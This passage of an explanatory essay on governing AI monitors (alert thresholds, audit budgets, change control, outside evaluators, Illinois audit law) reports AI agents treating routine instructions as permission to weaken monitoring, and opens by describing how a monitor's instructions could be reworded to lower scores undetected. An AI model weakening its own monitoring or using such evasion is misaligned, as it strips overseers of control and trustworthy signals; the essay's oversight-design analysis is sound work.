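Someone could avoid these checks by leaving the threshold alone and rewording the monitor's instructions so that every action scored 0.25 lower. The lowest flagged score would still be 2.33. Inspectors could detect this by having the monitor score the same stored actions every week and looking for a shift in the scores.

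None of these signs would show that reviewers had started to rush, so the company would still need planted attacks in the review queue to detect it.

### Agents and employees who weaken safeguards

In October 2026, OpenAI said its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, The Straits Times reported. Companies therefore need to keep monitored systems from changing monitor settings. NIST recommends giving users, and programs that act on their behalf, only the access their work requires. An AI agent is such a program, and it often runs with the permissions of the person who started it. A safety engineer who asks an agent to tidy configuration files may therefore also be giving it the power to change the alert threshold.

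The simplest protection is to allow threshold changes only from a separate account that agents can't use. A second AI model is a poor substitute for a human approver because it may accept the first model's reasoning, as Anthropic's new monitors would have done in the company's most serious security-test incident.

Employees can also weaken safeguards by mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was building controls to prevent its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the ones it had just introduced. It also had software that reviewed changes to infrastructure code before they took effect. These measures should help against mistakes, but a manager who wanted weaker monitoring would probably ask for an exception, and Anthropic did not say who could grant one.

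### Delays, emergencies and unread approvals

Change control also delays good changes. If a bug makes the monitor flag harmless actions and approving the fix takes two days, a team that does 200 audits a day may waste up to 400 of them. Anthropic accepted a much longer delay when it froze training environments for a month, and it required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

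A plan like the FDA's would shorten most delays. The company could let staff make any change that keeps the estimated catch rate at 24% or more, provided they run the comparison, log the change and send the notices. The limit should be a fixed figure, because if the plan allowed any change that lowered the rate by one percentage point or less, six changes could take it from 26% to 20% without anyone reviewing the total.

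Some changes are too urgent to wait even for the comparison. NIST's advice on deleting or moving logs allows an exception to two-person approval when public safety requires an immediate response. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before its validation is complete, but recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations and considering restrictions on its use.

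Anyone on duty should be able to pause the agents, because a mistaken pause usually only delays work. Raising the monitor's alert threshold in an emergency is riskier. One person could be allowed to raise it for 24 hours, after which the old value would return and reviewers would audit the actions the monitor had not flagged. They might still find a harmful action too late to prevent the damage. The company should also count these emergencies, since a team that declares one every week is probably using them to avoid review.

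The hardest failure to prevent is an approver signing without reading the request, or reading it and signing as a formality, like the second person on U.S. Bank's validations. A company can test for this much as it tests its reviewers, by occasionally submitting a request whose evidence contradicts its stated reason. Keeping routine changes out of the queue also helps, because an approver can spend an hour on each of three requests a month but probably not on each of 50.

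A second approver may add less protection than expected. If each approver assumes the other has checked the evidence, the two may notice fewer bad requests than one person who knows that nobody else will check it.

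## Who should hold the threshold and the audit budget

An approval procedure needs someone with the authority to refuse a change. The company could give that authority to the team running the agents, its safety team, a board committee, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The speeds in this table are rough guesses for a routine threshold change.

| Holder | What it knows | What it gains from a weak setting | How fast it can act | Who can remove it |
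|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team running the agents | How the agents work and which flags are routine | Fewer interruptions | Minutes | Its managers |
| Internal safety team | The monitor, its test results and the queue | A shorter queue | Hours | The company's leadership |
| Board committee | What managers tell it | Lower costs and earlier products | Weeks | The full board or the shareholders |
| Outside evaluator | What the company lets it see | A better chance of keeping its access | Days if it works on site | Usually the company |
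| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Less conflict with an important industry | Months | The government or legislature |

The people who know most about a monitor tend to gain most from weakening it. An engineering team can tell immediately that a burst of flags comes from a new tool, but every flag takes up its working time. A regulator loses no time to flags but might not hear of the new tool for months. A board committee can overrule any manager, but it depends on managers for its information. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer removed the references to alert caps from a presentation before it reached the chief executive.

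An outsider could take over the audit budget more easily than the threshold. Choosing a threshold requires knowing how the monitor scores the current agents' work, which can change with every new model. Choosing an audit budget mostly means weighing how much a missed harmful action matters against the cost of more reviewers. AI companies have no special expertise in that, particularly when the harm would fall on other people.

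### What each holder can do alone

Suppose the safety team controls the threshold, the finance department controls the audit budget, and reviewers start with the highest scores. Reviewers then audit all the flags or as many as the budget allows, whichever is fewer. In the worked example, the catch rate falls from 37% to 19% whether finance cuts the budget to 200 audits a week or the safety team raises the threshold until there are only 200 flags.

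An ordinary split, in which one department sets the alert threshold and another sets the audit budget, makes the system easier to weaken than to strengthen, when weakening it should be harder. Either department can weaken it alone, but strengthening it takes both. Extra audits find nothing more unless reviewers start reading below the threshold, and the extra flags from a lower threshold are useless if nobody has time to read them.

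The department with the money also gains influence over the threshold, because a growing backlog will probably lead the safety team to raise it.

A party that controls only the threshold can do damage by lowering it. This produces more flags without increasing the audit budget, so reviewers who choose flags at random would catch fewer harmful actions. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would avoid that loss, but thousands of unread flags a week would pressure reviewers to hurry. A manager who wanted to get rid of the monitor could lower its threshold in the name of caution, then use complaints about the extra flags as a reason to remove it.

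### Joint consent and floors

A better rule would let either party strengthen the settings but require both to agree before weakening them. The company would use the lower of the two thresholds the parties proposed and the higher of the two audit budgets. Whoever lowered the threshold would also need the power to add audits, since lowering the threshold without adding audits can reduce the catch rate.

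The drawback is that a party that doesn't pay for audits can ask for too many. Suppose an outside evaluator lowers the threshold from 2.33 to 2.05 and orders an audit of every flag. The number of flags doubles to about 2,000 a week, and the catch rate rises from 37% to 48%. At 20 minutes each, the extra 1,000 audits take 333 hours a week, enough work for more than eight full-time reviewers. The company might reasonably think those reviewers would do more good elsewhere. Such demands could also accumulate if the company can't loosen the settings without the evaluator's consent. The company could limit the problem by letting changes the evaluator makes alone expire after 30 days and by agreeing in advance how many extra audits the evaluator can order.

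A floor is simpler, because the outside party sets a minimum, such as 900 audits a week, and the company decides everything above it. The outsider doesn't have to be available for every change, but a fixed number of audits catches a smaller share of harmful actions as agents do more work. Auditing the 900 highest-scoring of 100,000 actions catches 36% of harmful ones. If the agents took a million actions, the same 900 audits would catch 13%. A floor of nine audits per 1,000 actions would keep the rate at 36%, but the company would have to hire reviewers as fast as it added agents.

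### Financial audits and nuclear inspections

Financial auditors control their own threshold but not their budget, which comes from the fee the client pays. They can't check every transaction, so they set a materiality level, the size of error they consider worth pursuing because it could change an investor's decisions. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. Since 2002, US law has required a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to hire, pay and supervise a listed company's auditor.

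The fee can still influence the materiality level. In one common sampling method, an auditor who wants 95% confidence and expects no errors tests a number of items equal to about three times the account's total value divided by the tolerable error. For $1 billion of customer debts and a tolerable error of $5 million, that is 600 items. Doubling the tolerable error to $10 million halves the sample to 300. So although the client can't change the materiality level, bargaining the fee down by half gives the auditor a reason to double it.

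Professional standards and the risk of lawsuits discourage financial auditors from setting the materiality threshold, the size below which they treat errors as unimportant, too high. In Britain, auditors of listed companies also publish the threshold, so investors can see if it jumps. But a dishonest company can then keep its errors just below it. In 1999, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies against relying solely on the rule of thumb that errors under 5% are immaterial. They said a smaller error could still be material if, for example, it turned a loss into a profit. A similar rule for AI agents would send some kinds of action to an auditor regardless of their suspicion score.

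The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, also sets its own detection goals. It looks for losses of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, either of which is roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect such a loss within a month if the material could go straight into a weapon, and within three months if it is in used reactor fuel. For material that would first need enrichment or irradiation, the goal is a year.

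The agency inspects most of the member states that approve its budget. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the member states held the budget to roughly zero growth after inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under inspection kept rising. In 2003 they agreed to a substantial increase, phased in over several years. Growth has mostly been slow since, and voluntary contributions, especially from the United States, have paid for part of the work. The 8-kilogram goal for plutonium stayed the same throughout, so it did not reflect how tight the budget was.

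More money would not always be enough to meet the goal. Suppose a large plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. A yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a loss of 8 kilograms only about 6% of the time. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent checks. An independent body could likewise set a detection goal that an AI monitor is unable to meet.

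No single country can cut the IAEA's budget, a protection that AI evaluators usually lack. AI companies could provide similar protection by paying into a common fund, like the one that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. But there are only a handful of large developers, so each would have more influence over the fund than most countries have over the IAEA. A shared budget also doesn't guarantee access. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors from working there.

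### Examiners inside banks

The OCC, the regulator that examined U.S. Bank, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest US banks all year. The banks pay for them through compulsory fees but don't choose the examiners or set the fees. The examiners can demand records, and the OCC can order a bank to change its controls, including their settings.

On-site oversight was not enough at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners there. That January, the bank's chief investment office exceeded a limit on its estimated trading risk. The bank then adopted a new risk model that cut the office's estimate by about half, which put it back within the limit. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the bank had told the OCC about both the breach and the new model, but the OCC did not follow up. The office lost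 about $6 billion that year.

The new model made a warning disappear without making the activity any safer, just as raising an alert threshold does. The examiners had the information, but it was among many routine reports. A team inside an AI company could make the same mistake unless one member is responsible for checking every change to the monitor's settings.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic has compared its new arrangement with METR to these resident examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

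CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

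METR's team can probably see the monitor's settings, since Anthropic's risk staff would need them. But the announced terms give it no power to change a threshold, order more audits or block a cut to the audit budget. Its influence comes from what it publishes. It had already published criticism in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February report on AI-accelerated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Such criticism may embarrass a company into changing a setting, though the decision remains with the company.

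Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with the same access as employees also receive as many documents, so they might spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

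Krell is right that six people can't inspect everything. If they each spent 40 hours a week on 20-minute audits, they could do 720, fewer than the 1,000 weekly flags in the worked example. Checking the settings takes much less time. If a planted attack takes an hour to write, 80 planted attacks and 100 audits just below the threshold would take about 113 hours, or about half the team's weekly hours. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. A small team can find serious faults, but a clean result from it is weak evidence about the areas it did not reach.

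Donors fund METR, which announced about $71 million in new commitments in August, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. But it does depend on AI companies for access, and that can affect what evaluators write. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

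The same article describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect trade secrets, but it would make it hard to plant an attack without alerting the people being tested.

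### Illinois's yearly audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

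The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

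Whether the auditor examines an alert threshold or audit budget depends largely on what the developer has promised. If the developer's published safety framework commits it to 900 audits a week, the auditor can count them. If the framework gives no number, the auditor might still look at the review team as part of the internal controls, but would have no figure to compare it with. Either way, the auditor can only recommend a change.

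The state has somewhat more power. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if a developer breaks its own framework. But, as in California, the developer writes that framework and can weaken it without anyone's consent if it publishes a justification. The law therefore lets outsiders see some settings and enforce the developer's commitments, but not decide what those commitments should be.

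The ban on payment by results also leaves part of the Gujarat problem unsolved, because an auditor known to be lenient could still win next year's contract. Illinois could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a levy. It already plans to charge large developers the cost of administering the law, but not of the audits.

### Developer control or independent control

People who favour developer control argue that outsiders know too little and act too slowly. The investor David Sacks has said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). UK AISI,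 which evaluates AI models for the British government, also thinks the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An outsider who can't tell whether a system is safe could easily choose a bad threshold, and the company could then blame the outsider for whatever went wrong.

Not all of the companies oppose outside checks. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, Anthropic supported the Illinois law and OpenAI endorsed it.

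Supporters of independent control reply that knowledge is of little use if the party that has it also has a reason to ignore it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, argues that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Companies can also revise their own promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and had published documents showing the changes. The revision may have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

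The disagreement depends partly on whether it is easier to give outsiders the knowledge or insiders the right incentives. The METR arrangement suggests that a company can share much of the knowledge if it wants to. Incentives are harder to change. However, a manager with a protected audit budget would have less reason to skip audits than the company's leadership, as in the theory of delegation as commitment.

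The argument from speed also applies to some decisions much more than others. Someone may need to pause an agent or lower a threshold in the middle of the night, but a company hardly ever needs to dismiss half its auditors that urgently. TechNet's objection is likewise stronger against having an auditor judge whether oversight is "adequate" than against having one check that the company did 900 audits.

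The best arrangement is therefore probably to divide control between the developer and an independent party. The developer would adjust the threshold day to day, and the independent party would set the minimum number of audits. Any change that lowered the estimated catch rate below an agreed figure would need the independent party's approval. No AI company is known to have tried this, so its costs are uncertain. The independent party would also need funding that the developer couldn't withdraw. Otherwise it might end up like the IAEA in the 1990s, which had the same goals and more to inspect on a flat budget.
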